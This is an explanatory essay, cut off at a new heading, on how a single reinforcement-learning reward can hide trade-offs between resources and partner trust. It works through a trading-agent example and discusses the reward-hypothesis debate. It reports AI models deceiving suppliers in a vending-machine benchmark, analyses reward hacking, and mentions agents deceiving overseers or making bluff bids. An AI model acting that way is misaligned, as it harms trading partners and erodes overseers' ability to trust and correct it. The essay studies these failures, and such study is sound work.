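# How a single reward can hide trade-offs between resources and trust, and ways to keep the two separate

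## Rewards, resources and trust: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the outcome, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, robot control and, more recently, training language models. The agent usually receives exactly one reward per step, however many things its designers care about.

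A single reward causes little trouble for a chess program, but it causes more when the agent deals with people or firms that can stop doing business with it. Every deal made by a program that buys supplies for a company affects at least the money the company keeps and the supplier's willingness to deal with it again. A designer who wants one reward has to combine both into one number, in which a gain in money can hide a loss of trust. The designer can look for a better single number, or keep two numbers and use an explicit rule to choose between them.

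### How a reinforcement learner works

Sutton and Barto set out the standard account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. They divide the world into the agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards.

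One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. It earns +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Even this simple reward contains an exchange rate, since the −3 makes one rescue as bad as losing three cans. The robot learns under this rate, which the designer chose.

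The agent aims at the long-run total of its rewards, which has the name *return*. Later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later is multiplied by γ, and one that arrives two steps later by γ². At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Murphy's overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

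Murphy gives a second interpretation of γ that suits dealings between trading partners. An agent with discount factor γ behaves as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the interaction. At γ = 0.95, the interaction would last about twenty more steps on average.

Actions can have uncertain results, so the agent maximises the *expected* return, an average over the possible outcomes. The value of a state under a particular policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state.

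### One number or several

In Sutton and Barto's framework, a state can be a long list of sensor readings and an action can be a list of settings, but rewards are "always single numbers". A single number is called a scalar, so this kind of reward is called a *scalar reward*. Sutton and Barto think a scalar reward can express any goal, an idea they call the reward hypothesis, and most of the field has worked as if they were right. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes research on planning and learning as "largely focused on single-objective settings".

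In multi-objective reinforcement learning, states, actions and policies stay the same, but at each step the agent receives a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of the return, which is also a list, with a separate discounted sum of rewards for each objective. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives each objective its own discount factor, so a designer could look further ahead for trust than for money.

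Lists of numbers, unlike single numbers, can't always be ranked. If policy A earns more money than policy B but leaves less trust, neither policy's list is larger in any obvious sense. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that such lists, or vector values, specify only a "partial ordering" of policies, which means that some pairs have a clear winner and others have none.

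One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available option dominates it. There are usually several such options, and switching between them means giving up something on one dimension to gain on another. The lists of returns that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve make up the *Pareto front*.

Dominance can throw out bad options, but it cannot choose among the Pareto-optimal ones. For that, somebody has to supply a preference. The commonest way is *scalarisation*, which is any rule that turns the list into one number. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

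u = w₁ × (return in resources) + w₂ × (return in trust)

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Once the designer has fixed them, the problem has a single objective and ordinary methods can solve it. If both weights are above zero, the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Other rules multiply the entries, take the worst of them, or require a minimum for one. Researchers usually require such a rule to be monotonic, meaning that more of one objective, with no less of another, counts as better.

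### Resources and trust

*Resources* here are whatever the agent or its owner gains and holds for itself, such as money, energy or a score on a task. They are comparatively easy to count, for example by reading a bank statement or a battery gauge.

*Social trust* is a partner's willingness to rely on the agent. For example, a supplier who trusts a buyer will ship goods before being paid, accept the buyer's word about a faulty batch without sending an inspector, and remain willing to do business the next month. The *trust level* is a number that represents this willingness.

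Trust behaves like a stock, which in economics means a quantity that exists at a given moment and carries over to the next. The water in a bath is a stock, and the water coming through the tap or leaving by the drain is a flow. Each exchange adds to trust or reduces it, and the next exchange starts from the level that remains. So the supplier's response today depends on exchanges that ended long ago. Sutton and Barto require a learning agent's state to include everything about past interaction that makes a difference to the future. An agent whose state includes neither the trust level nor the history needed to work it out therefore lacks information it needs to predict what its partner will do.

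Money in the bank is also a stock, but the agent's owner holds it and can spend it at will, whereas the supplier holds the trust. Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, and that includes a partner's trust. An agent cannot simply set that trust to 10. It can only act and wait for the partner to revise an opinion that the agent often sees only through its effects, such as the terms on offer or the number of checks.

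Trust also tends to rise slowly and fall fast. One plausible reason is that a supplier learns less from a fair deal than from a broken promise. A buyer who plans to cheat later will also deal fairly at first, but an honest buyer seldom breaks a promise. If the supplier leaves, the buyer has no further exchanges in which to win the trust back, so the loss can be permanent in a way that a gain is not. Still, a partner with long good experience may forgive a lapse, and a favour that takes sacrifice can win goodwill quickly.

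### A trading agent and its supplier

Consider an agent that trades repeatedly with one supplier. In each exchange it has four options:

| Action | Change in resources | Change in trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squeeze | +8 | −6 |
| Fair deal | +1 | +1 |
| Concede | −6 | +8 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a vector reward. Squeezing means forcing the supplier down to a painful price. The agent gains 8 units of resources, and the supplier's trust drops by 6. Conceding means accepting terms that are bad for the agent and good for the supplier. Trust starts at 5. If it ever reaches 0 or below, the supplier leaves for good, and every later exchange is "no deal".

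Whether a squeeze loses the supplier depends on the level of trust beforehand. An agent that squeezes in the first exchange takes trust from 5 to −1 and loses the supplier at once. One fair deal first raises trust only to 6, so a squeeze brings it to 0 and still loses the supplier. After two fair deals trust is 7, and a squeeze lowers it to 1. The supplier stays, but the agent needs six more fair deals to get back to 7. A concession raises trust much faster, from 5 to 13 in one exchange, but the agent gives up 6 in resources.

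For a single exchange, the fair deal dominates no deal because it is better on both resources and trust. Squeeze, concede and the fair deal are all Pareto-optimal, because squeeze has the most resources, concede has the most trust, and the fair deal has more trust than squeeze and more resources than concede.

A weighted sum ranks the four outcomes, but the order depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.7 on resources and 0.3 on trust, squeeze scores 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.8, the fair deal 1, no deal 0, and concede −1.8. If the weights are swapped, concede scores 3.8 and squeeze −1.8. Equal weights produce a three-way tie between squeeze, concede and the fair deal. The table gives no basis for choosing the weights. Trust also has no natural unit. If the designer had measured it on a scale twice as fine, every figure in the last column would double. Under the original weights, concede would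 then score 0.6 and beat no deal, although the supplier would feel the same as before.

Discounting also affects which choice is better, even for an agent that counts only resources. Such an agent might squeeze the other party once, gaining 8 and then nothing, or make fair deals forever, gaining 1 each time. The fair deals are worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9, which makes them the better choice, but only 5 at γ = 0.8, which makes squeezing better.

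The numbers are invented and simplified, but small enough to check by hand. Real trust does not change by the same fixed amount every time, and suppliers do not publish exact figures for it.

### Several meanings of "reward collapse"

The literature on language models uses "reward collapse" for a number of different faults, and the differences are easy to miss.

In the 2023 paper *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai, Lee and Su used the term "reward collapse" for a fault in reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. They found that training on rankings of answers can push the scores towards the same distribution whatever the prompt. One distribution doesn't suit every prompt, because a request for a short story has answers of every quality, whereas a question about a capital city has answers that are right or wrong.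 They traced the fault to a training objective that depends too little on the prompt.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, use "collapse" differently, to mean that a training run degenerates. They trained a small reasoning model on mathematics problems with a bonus for short correct answers, and in some runs they also applied a length term to wrong answers. They counted a run as collapsed when the reasoning became very short, which on their main test meant under 500 tokens (word fragments), and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. Every run with the length term on wrong answers collapsed. Even with a weight of 0.01 on that term, accuracy fell from 88.8% before training to 65.8% after 1,200 steps, and average output fell from 5,553 tokens to 901. Leaving the term off was safer, but one of the two runs without it also collapsed.

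Two other papers broaden the term further. *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses it for a drift during training towards prompts on which all of a model's attempts earn much the same reward, leaving the model little to learn from. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses it for training that broke down quickly because many samples shared a long identical opening.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the term *collapse* in the sense closest to the one needed here. They studied a common training method in which a language model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training favours that answer. Liu and colleagues used "collapse" to describe how different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages,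 which they showed can happen with this method.

Their examples contain two kinds of loss. Two answers with totals of 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do two answers with totals of 0 and 2. The division causes this loss, because the sums still differed before it. The addition causes the other kind. Suppose there are three answers and two rewards, and the first two answers earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1 and all three advantages are 0, so training treats the answers as equal although they succeeded at different things. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards first is a many-to-one mapping, which discards information about trade-offs between them.

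From here on, *reward collapse* means this last kind of loss, for any scalarisation and any learning agent. It occurs when two different vector rewards, such as two different mixes of resources and trust, become the same single number. This can happen without any fault in the training. Lee and colleagues could see their collapse in falling accuracy and shrinking answers, but an agent that learns from a collapsed reward may improve steadily by that reward. A designer who records only the total cannot tell afterwards which mix produced it.

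## How one number cancels a gain against a loss of trust

Suppose the designer of the trading agent values a unit of trust the same as a unit of resources and adds the two columns of the table. A squeeze then scores 8 − 6 = 2, a fair deal 1 + 1 = 2, and a concession −6 + 8 = 2. With weights of one half each, all three would score 1 and still tie. Only "no deal" gets a different score, which is 0 in both cases.

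### What the learner receives

An agent that squeezes has access to its own action, but unless its state includes trust, the only information it receives about the effect is the reward of 2.

Suppose a simple learner is trained on that number, and every exchange is with a new supplier whose trust stands at 5. The learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting at 0. After each exchange, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it got. If it tries a squeeze first and keeps squeezing, the estimate for squeezing rises to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542, and approaches 2. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore squeeze forever if it tried a squeeze first, or deal fairly forever if it tried a fair deal first. If the designer makes it try every action now and then, all three estimates approach 2, and more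 data only confirms that the actions are tied.

The original two numbers can't be recovered from a sum of 2, because every pair of the form (1 + k, 1 − k) adds up to 2. The squeeze (8, −6), the fair deal (1, 1) and the concession (−6, 8) all fit this form, with k equal to 7, 0 and −7. So does (101, −99), where k is 100 and the result is a catastrophe for the supplier. Observing more rewards doesn't help, since a million rewards of 2 are as consistent with a million squeezes as with a million fair deals.

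Changing the weights moves the ties but doesn't remove them. At 0.7 on resources and 0.3 on trust, the squeeze no longer ties with the fair deal or the concession, but a hypothetical deal worth (+5, +1) would match its score of 3.8. Gaining 3 in resources and losing 7 in trust always leaves the score unchanged under these weights. More complex rules have the same defect. Multiplying the two entries gives −48 for both the squeeze and the concession, and taking the worse entry gives −6 for both. No continuous rule can turn two freely varying numbers into one without some ties.

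If the changes in resources and trust are whole numbers, the designer can keep them distinguishable in a single score by counting trust at 1.01 instead of 1. The three deals then score 1.94, 2.01 and 2.08, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the change in trust from the decimals. For example, 1.94 is 2 minus six hundredths, so trust fell by 6. But an error of a few hundredths in either measurement would make this method fail, and nobody measures a supplier's trust that precisely.

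### Ten exchanges

Now let the agent trade ten times, and whenever a supplier leaves, let a new one take its place with trust at 5. An agent that always squeezes then loses a supplier every time, and the single reward does not register it:

| Conduct over ten exchanges | Resources | Trust | Sum | Suppliers lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always squeeze | +80 | −60 | 20 | 10 |
| Always deal fairly | +10 | +10 | 20 | 0 |
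| Always concede | −60 | +80 | 20 | 0 |
| Concede, then squeeze, in turn | +10 | +10 | 20 | 0 |

Every ten-step sequence of the three deals has a total reward of 20, and there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such sequences. Discounting does not distinguish them either, because each sequence gives a reward of 2 at every step.

The plain sum fails to favour fairness here largely because the agent can replace the suppliers it loses. If the first supplier were the only one, an agent that squeezed it would collect one reward of 2 and then nothing, against 20 for fair dealing, so even the plain sum would favour fairness. This is the basis of the reply, discussed in the next section, that a far-sighted agent already takes the value of trust into account. The danger is greatest where partners are easy to replace, as on a large marketplace, because the agent never suffers the consequences of destroying their trust.

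Even two separate totals can hide swings in trust, as the last row of the table shows. Alternating concessions and squeezes produces the same two totals as ten fair deals. The supplier's trust ends at 15 in both cases, but with alternation it changes by 6 or 8 points at every exchange, and adding up these changes over time cancels gains against losses. A designer who cares about the swings has to keep the record of each exchange as well as the two totals.

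### Choosing the weights afterwards

Designers often find out what they care about only after seeing what an agent does. Suppose the company stores the agent's reward after each exchange, and a year later decides that trust should have counted three times as much as resources, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. It wants to rescore the ten old exchanges. Write R for the total change in resources, T for the total change in trust and S for their sum, which is all the log contains. The new score is

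0.25R + 0.75T = 0.25S + 0.5T = 5 + 0.5T

The log supplies the 5 but not T. If the agent squeezed throughout, T was −60 and the new score is −25. If it dealt fairly, the new score is 10, and if it conceded every time, 45. The log shows ten entries of 2 in all three cases, so the company cannot tell whether the year was good or bad by its own revised standard. A record of the actions would help only if someone also knew how each action had affected trust, and outside an invented example no table lists those effects. Storing trust in a second column would have taken almost no extra work.

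### When trust never enters the number

In the cases above, someone measured trust but hid the result by adding it to resources. Often nobody measures trust at all. If the trading agent's reward counts only resources, the four options score +8, +1, −6 and 0. The options no longer tie, and squeezing scores far above the rest, so an agent that tries every action now and then will learn to squeeze. *Cancelling* and *omission* need different repairs. A designer who has cancelled trust already has the figures and can stop adding them together, but one who has omitted it needs a new measurement, which may be hard to get.

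A current test of AI agents shows omission in a setting close to the running example. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers by email. The model is told that the judges will look "solely" at its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three new models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 per soda, told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

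The balances are a poor guide to which models lied. The highest earner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515 and by Andon Labs' account never lied, while GPT-6 Sol ended with $14,428 on average and Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The testers found the lies by reading emails and the models' reasoning. The result shows that a score of this kind reveals little about conduct. It does not show that leaving trust out taught the models to lie, because the bank balance here is a test score and not a reward they trained on.

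Economists worked out decades ago what happens when a human worker's reward omits part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a *principal*, such as an employer, who pays an *agent*, such as an employee, to do several tasks. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how strong the bonus should be if teachers do shift their effort this way.

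In their model the worker divides effort between tasks at some personal cost, and the employer pays a basic wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Say that the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. The best rate is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each extra unit that goes into the measured one. If B₁ is 2, B₂ is 3 and the fraction is 0.5, the best rate is 2 − (3 × 0.5) = 0.5, a quarter of what it would be if the second task did not exist. If B₂ is 4, the best rate is zero. So the best bonus can be zero even when the measurement is good, because a bonus draws effort away from work that nobody can measure.

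Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme version, using the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can measure the builder's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to the homeowner. If there is any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into it. If there is any penalty on punctuality, the builder is late and works less overall. The homeowner does best by paying a fixed price and politely asking for what they want.

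That remedy does not work for a reinforcement learner. The proof assumes that the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide that work as the homeowner asks. An agent that starts with no habits has no reason to prefer one action to another if every action earns the same reward, so the equivalent of a fixed wage would not train it. The distortion would still run in the same direction, because that requires only an agent that responds to rewards and has limited effort to divide. The model also covers contracts based on a few aggregate signals about many activities, so it can represent a gain in one activity cancelling a loss in another, as well as activities that are left out of the measure. The paper lists "goodwill", meaning customers' satisfaction and loyalty, among the assets that are impossible to measure, and this is very close to a supplier's trust.

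*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to an employment contract and argues that it is routinely impossible to specify either one perfectly, so designers cannot count on preventing omissions by including everything they want. Some of what a designer wants is beyond any known learning technique, and some of it cannot be successfully deployed as a reward.

How much the gaps matter depends on how far the omitted thing can fall. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a machine that improves only some of the attributes its owner values, in a world where having more of one attribute means having less of another. They proved that if the machine settles in some state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could trade a little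 of it for more of an attribute in its objective, so it would not have settled yet. This may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable. A further theorem gives conditions under which the owner's loss can be arbitrarily large, one of which is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The trading agent can do only limited damage with a single supplier before that supplier walks away, but with endless replacements it can destroy another 6 units of trust at every exchange.

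### Does every incomplete score distort?

A more sweeping claim appeared in March 2026. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, set out to prove that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever the method of training. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, where N is at least 2.
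2. The evaluation projects these N dimensions onto a smaller number, K. The projection can take any form.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

Their main result uses the first four. To derive it, they model the agent as maximising a weighted sum of qualities. For each quality, w is its value to the principal and r is the reward the evaluation gives for it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent, relative to whatever goals the agent has absorbed from the principal. A quality that the evaluation covers gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and one that it misses gets only (1 − λ)w.

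Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to split between money and trust, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the principal values them equally, with w = 1 for both. The best split for the principal is 5 and 5. If the evaluation covers only money, with r = 1 and λ = ½, the agent gives money a weight of 1 and trust a weight of ½, so it spends 8 units on money and 2 on trust. The principal's total drops from 4.47 to 4.24, a loss of about 5%.

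The argument works with those weights, but the axioms do not imply them. Axiom 2 allows any projection, while the weights describe only those that keep K qualities and drop the rest. For example, an evaluation that reports money plus trust satisfies Axiom 2 because it turns two dimensions into one. It also equals the principal's objective, so the agent splits its effort 5 and 5 and there is no distortion. The conclusion needs the extra assumption that the evaluation omits some quality entirely, so the proof applies to omission and not to cancelling.

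Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that gives a single overall score controls only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the others uncontrolled. Their point holds for information, because the separate qualities can't be recovered from the score. But an agent needs only one direction to optimize, provided the principal's welfare rises in that direction.

The paper also claims that the agent's division of effort always differs from the ideal one and always leaves the principal worse off. That fails when the neglected quality was never worth any effort, because the agent then gives it none, as the principal would. The paper further claims that the problem grows without bound as agents gain tools, since evaluation covers an ever smaller share of the qualities. The share may well shrink if evaluators cannot keep up with the combinations of tools, but the principal's loss need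 not grow as a result. In the square-root example, the principal loses 5.1% when the evaluation covers one quality out of 2, 3.5% when it covers one out of 10, and 0.5% when it covers one out of 100. With more qualities, most of the effort goes to ones that the evaluation ignores equally, and the agent divides that effort sensibly using the goals it has absorbed.

The part of Wang and Huang's argument that holds up is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom had already shown, as Wang and Huang say of their main result, plus a useful way to rank qualities by how likely an agent is to neglect them. Wang and Huang leave reputation in repeated dealings to future work.

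The counterexample also shows when cancelling does harm. If a company will always value a unit of trust at one unit of money, whatever the circumstances, then ten squeezes and ten fair deals are worth the same to it, and a total of 20 hides nothing it cares about. Few companies can be confident of that. The rate may be wrong or may change, and the suppliers who bore the −60 had no say in setting it.

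### Putting reputation into the reward

An intuitive argument for giving an agent several internal quantities starts with a person who cares about both money and reputation. When offered a share in a profitable fraud, this person is tempted by the money but refuses because the fraud would put their reputation at risk. According to this argument, an agent trained on one number has nothing to stop it from accepting.

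Keeping resources and trust separate does let a designer see when an attractive offer comes with a large loss of trust. But a single number can also include reputation. Suppose the designer still adds resources and trust together, but counts any loss in either one double. The squeeze now scores 8 − 12 = −4, the concession −12 + 8 = −4 and the fair deal 2. This is an ordinary scalar reward, and in a single exchange it stops the fraud. It still hides the difference between the squeeze and the concession, which score the same, but an agent that is choosing the fair deal doesn't need to distinguish them.

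A trust term can also make an agent concede too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give an agent a little credit for reaching an intermediate goal on the way to its real one. In the paper's main example, even a small reward of this kind means that the policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate goal indefinitely. Trust is often an intermediate goal, which a company wants because it leads to better business later. With weights of 0.4 on resources and 0.6 on trust, a concession scores 2.4, a fair deal 1 and a squeeze −0.4. The trading agent would therefore concede ten times in a row, raising the supplier's trust to 85 but losing 60 in resources and never making any money from the supplier.

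Using separate quantities avoids this problem only if the designer specifies which quantities to include and how each one affects the agent's choices. If a quantity is merely subtracted from the reward as a penalty, the result is a scalar reward again. The intuition about the fraud isn't enough to make either decision. The person in the story had two conflicting considerations and also, somehow, a way of deciding between them.

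## Whether a single reward could be enough

Counting every loss double steered the trading agent away from the squeeze, and the reward was still a single number. A defender of single rewards would say that a careful designer can always find such a reward, whatever the goal. Since 2021, researchers have argued about that claim and proved several theorems about when it holds.

### The case for one number

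The idea that a single reward could be enough is the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, quote Sutton's version, in which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal the agent receives.

Sutton later argued with Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, that an agent picks up abilities while pursuing a reward. This is a different claim from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it put them, and bluff about the hiding places so that nobody steals them. The game-playing program AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, and it learned openings, tactics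 and endgames that earlier programmers had handled separately.

Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They also treat other agents as part of the environment, so an agent that can anticipate and influence its partners usually collects more reward. For example, an agent that has to negotiate for food may build long-term relationships because they improve the negotiations. By the same reasoning, a trading agent rewarded only for money would learn to maintain its supplier's trust, and the reward would not need to include trust.

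Silver and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They also expect that reward can produce social skills such as bluffing and hiding information, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the same process will produce trustworthy conduct.

### The reply from multi-objective researchers

Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues replied within months in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that maximising reward may explain a lot of intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. The disagreement goes back to at least 2015. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after a talk they gave that year, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

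Their technical objection is that some problems have Pareto-optimal policies that no weighted sum will select. They add that a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on one objective and uses the next only to break ties, has no scalar equivalent. This second claim is too strong when there are only a few options and their outcomes are certain. In the trading table, resources differ by at most 14 between options and trust by at least 1, so counting a unit of trust as 15 units of resources reproduces the trust-first order: concede 114, fair deal 16, no deal 0, squeeze −82. The claim becomes correct once outcomes are uncertain or trust can take any value on a continuous scale.

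A better argument for keeping objectives separate is that goals change. If the weights change, an agent that has seen only the weighted sum must learn again from new experience, whereas an agent that receives each objective separately can learn about all of them at once, including those that currently have little weight, and can adapt almost immediately. The company that changed its weights after a year could not rescore its log, and its agent would have to learn again for the same reason. This argument holds even if a perfect scalar exists for every goal, because the designer may not know today which scalar will be right next year.

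Silver and colleagues called the scalar problem the general one and multi-objective learning a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar problem is the special case, since a single reward is a list of length one. They are right about the definitions, but that doesn't show that methods built for lists learn as well or as efficiently as methods built for a single reward.

They also point out that an agent may want to persuade another agent to do something while preserving a long-term relationship of trust. They think this sophisticated use of language is far more likely to come from several objectives than from one, but they offer no experiment to support this. Silver and colleagues could reply that if losing trust reduces later reward, a single reward already counts against persuasion that damages trust.

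The evidence from biology for separate rewards is weaker than it looks. Animals have separate drives, even though evolution selects for reproduction alone. They can put off hunger for hours or days but have to deal with pain at once. Some brain regions may compare options on a common scale, but the weights change with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. An ordinary scalar reward can also depend on the state, so a designer could make it reward trust more when trust is low. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an agent trained on one number might develop internal rewards of its own, as animals did under evolution, but they think it more practical to design the separate rewards directly.

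Vamplew and colleagues' last argument is about the danger of general AI, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, and so learns to use tools, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and found a pebble-collecting corporation. They meant this as an attractive prospect. Vamplew and colleagues point out that it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource. They call unrestricted maximisation of a single reward "inherently dangerous". In a milder case, software that trades a household's solar power might increase its reward by making bluff bids, which would be unacceptable in a real market.

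One proposal is a "review-and-adjust" cycle, in which the agent learns a set of policies that cover different trade-offs. An overseer chooses one, watches the results, and then changes the trade-off, orders more training or adds an overlooked objective. If the agent meets a trade-off unlike any it has seen, it should hand the decision to a person or shut down safely if there is time.

The pebble agent is dangerous because its reward leaves out everything except pebbles. A single number that combined pebbles with human safety would be less dangerous, while separate rewards for pebbles and paperclips would be no safer than either alone. Having more rewards therefore doesn't by itself make an agent safer. Separate rewards do let an overseer inspect which trade-off the agent made and what else was available. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers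 or reason in ways they could not follow, and that their proposal does not guarantee control over it.

### When preferences fit a single number

Both papers argue mainly from examples. There is also a precise answer, which starts with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices under uncertainty. They considered someone who compares *lotteries*, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and they set out four axioms:

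- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no opinion is not allowed.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome C is mixed into both.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

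If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a single number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any preferences that we can represent this way satisfy all four axioms.

A company that always puts trust before resources violates continuity. Suppose it ranks three options, written as (change in resources, change in trust), in this order: a fair deal (+1, +1), a favour that earns nothing but wins the same trust (0, +1), and a squeeze (+8, −6). Continuity then requires some gamble between the fair deal and the squeeze to be exactly as good as the favour. If the squeeze has probability q, the expected change in trust is 1 − 7q, which is below the favour's 1 whenever q is above zero. The company therefore prefers the favour to the gamble even when the chance of a squeeze is one in a million.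 At q = 0 the gamble is the fair deal, which the company strictly prefers to the favour, so no value of q makes the gamble and the favour equally good.

The weight of 15 that worked for the table fails here. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss of trust is 0.000007, which at a weight of 15 equals about 0.0001 units of resources. The gamble yields one unit more than the favour, so it has the higher weighted sum. With a larger weight, the same problem occurs at a smaller probability.

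A defender of single rewards can reasonably answer that nobody should want to protect trust at any price. A company that did would pay any sum to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly annoying a supplier. People who say they want this usually mean they would pay a large but limited amount.

Limits on averages are harder to dismiss. Suppose the company wants as much money as possible, provided that suppliers' trust does not fall on average. It prefers no deal to a squeeze, because the squeeze breaks the rule. But suppose each option is instead combined with an even chance of a concession. No deal or a concession averages −3 in money and +4 in trust, while a squeeze or a concession averages +1 in both. Both gambles respect the rule, and the one with the squeeze earns more, so the company now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example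 for constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on the expected totals of others. The company's rule could be reasonable if it deals with many suppliers and cares about their average trust, although the suppliers it squeezes may object.

The four axioms aren't enough for reinforcement learning, which needs a reward at every step. A designer could define each step's reward as the change in utility it causes, but calculating that might require the entire history. Bowling and colleagues wanted a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience. They showed that this requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, adding the same first step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, so the step can weaken or erase the preference but not reverse it. A company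 that tolerates one squeeze but never two in a row violates the axiom, because it might prefer a squeeze to a fair deal at first but prefer the fair deal right after a squeeze.

Bowling and colleagues' main theorem covers preferences over lotteries on finite histories, with finitely many possible observations and actions. Such preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward and a discount factor for which the expected discounted total reward ranks the lotteries in the same order. The discount factor may vary from step to step, unlike the fixed γ in textbooks. Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute it, because they leave the reader to judge whether something that breaks an axiom still counts as a goal.

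Some violations of the fifth axiom are easy to fix. If the reward can depend on the supplier's trust or on the previous deal, the designer can score a second squeeze in a row differently from the first.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

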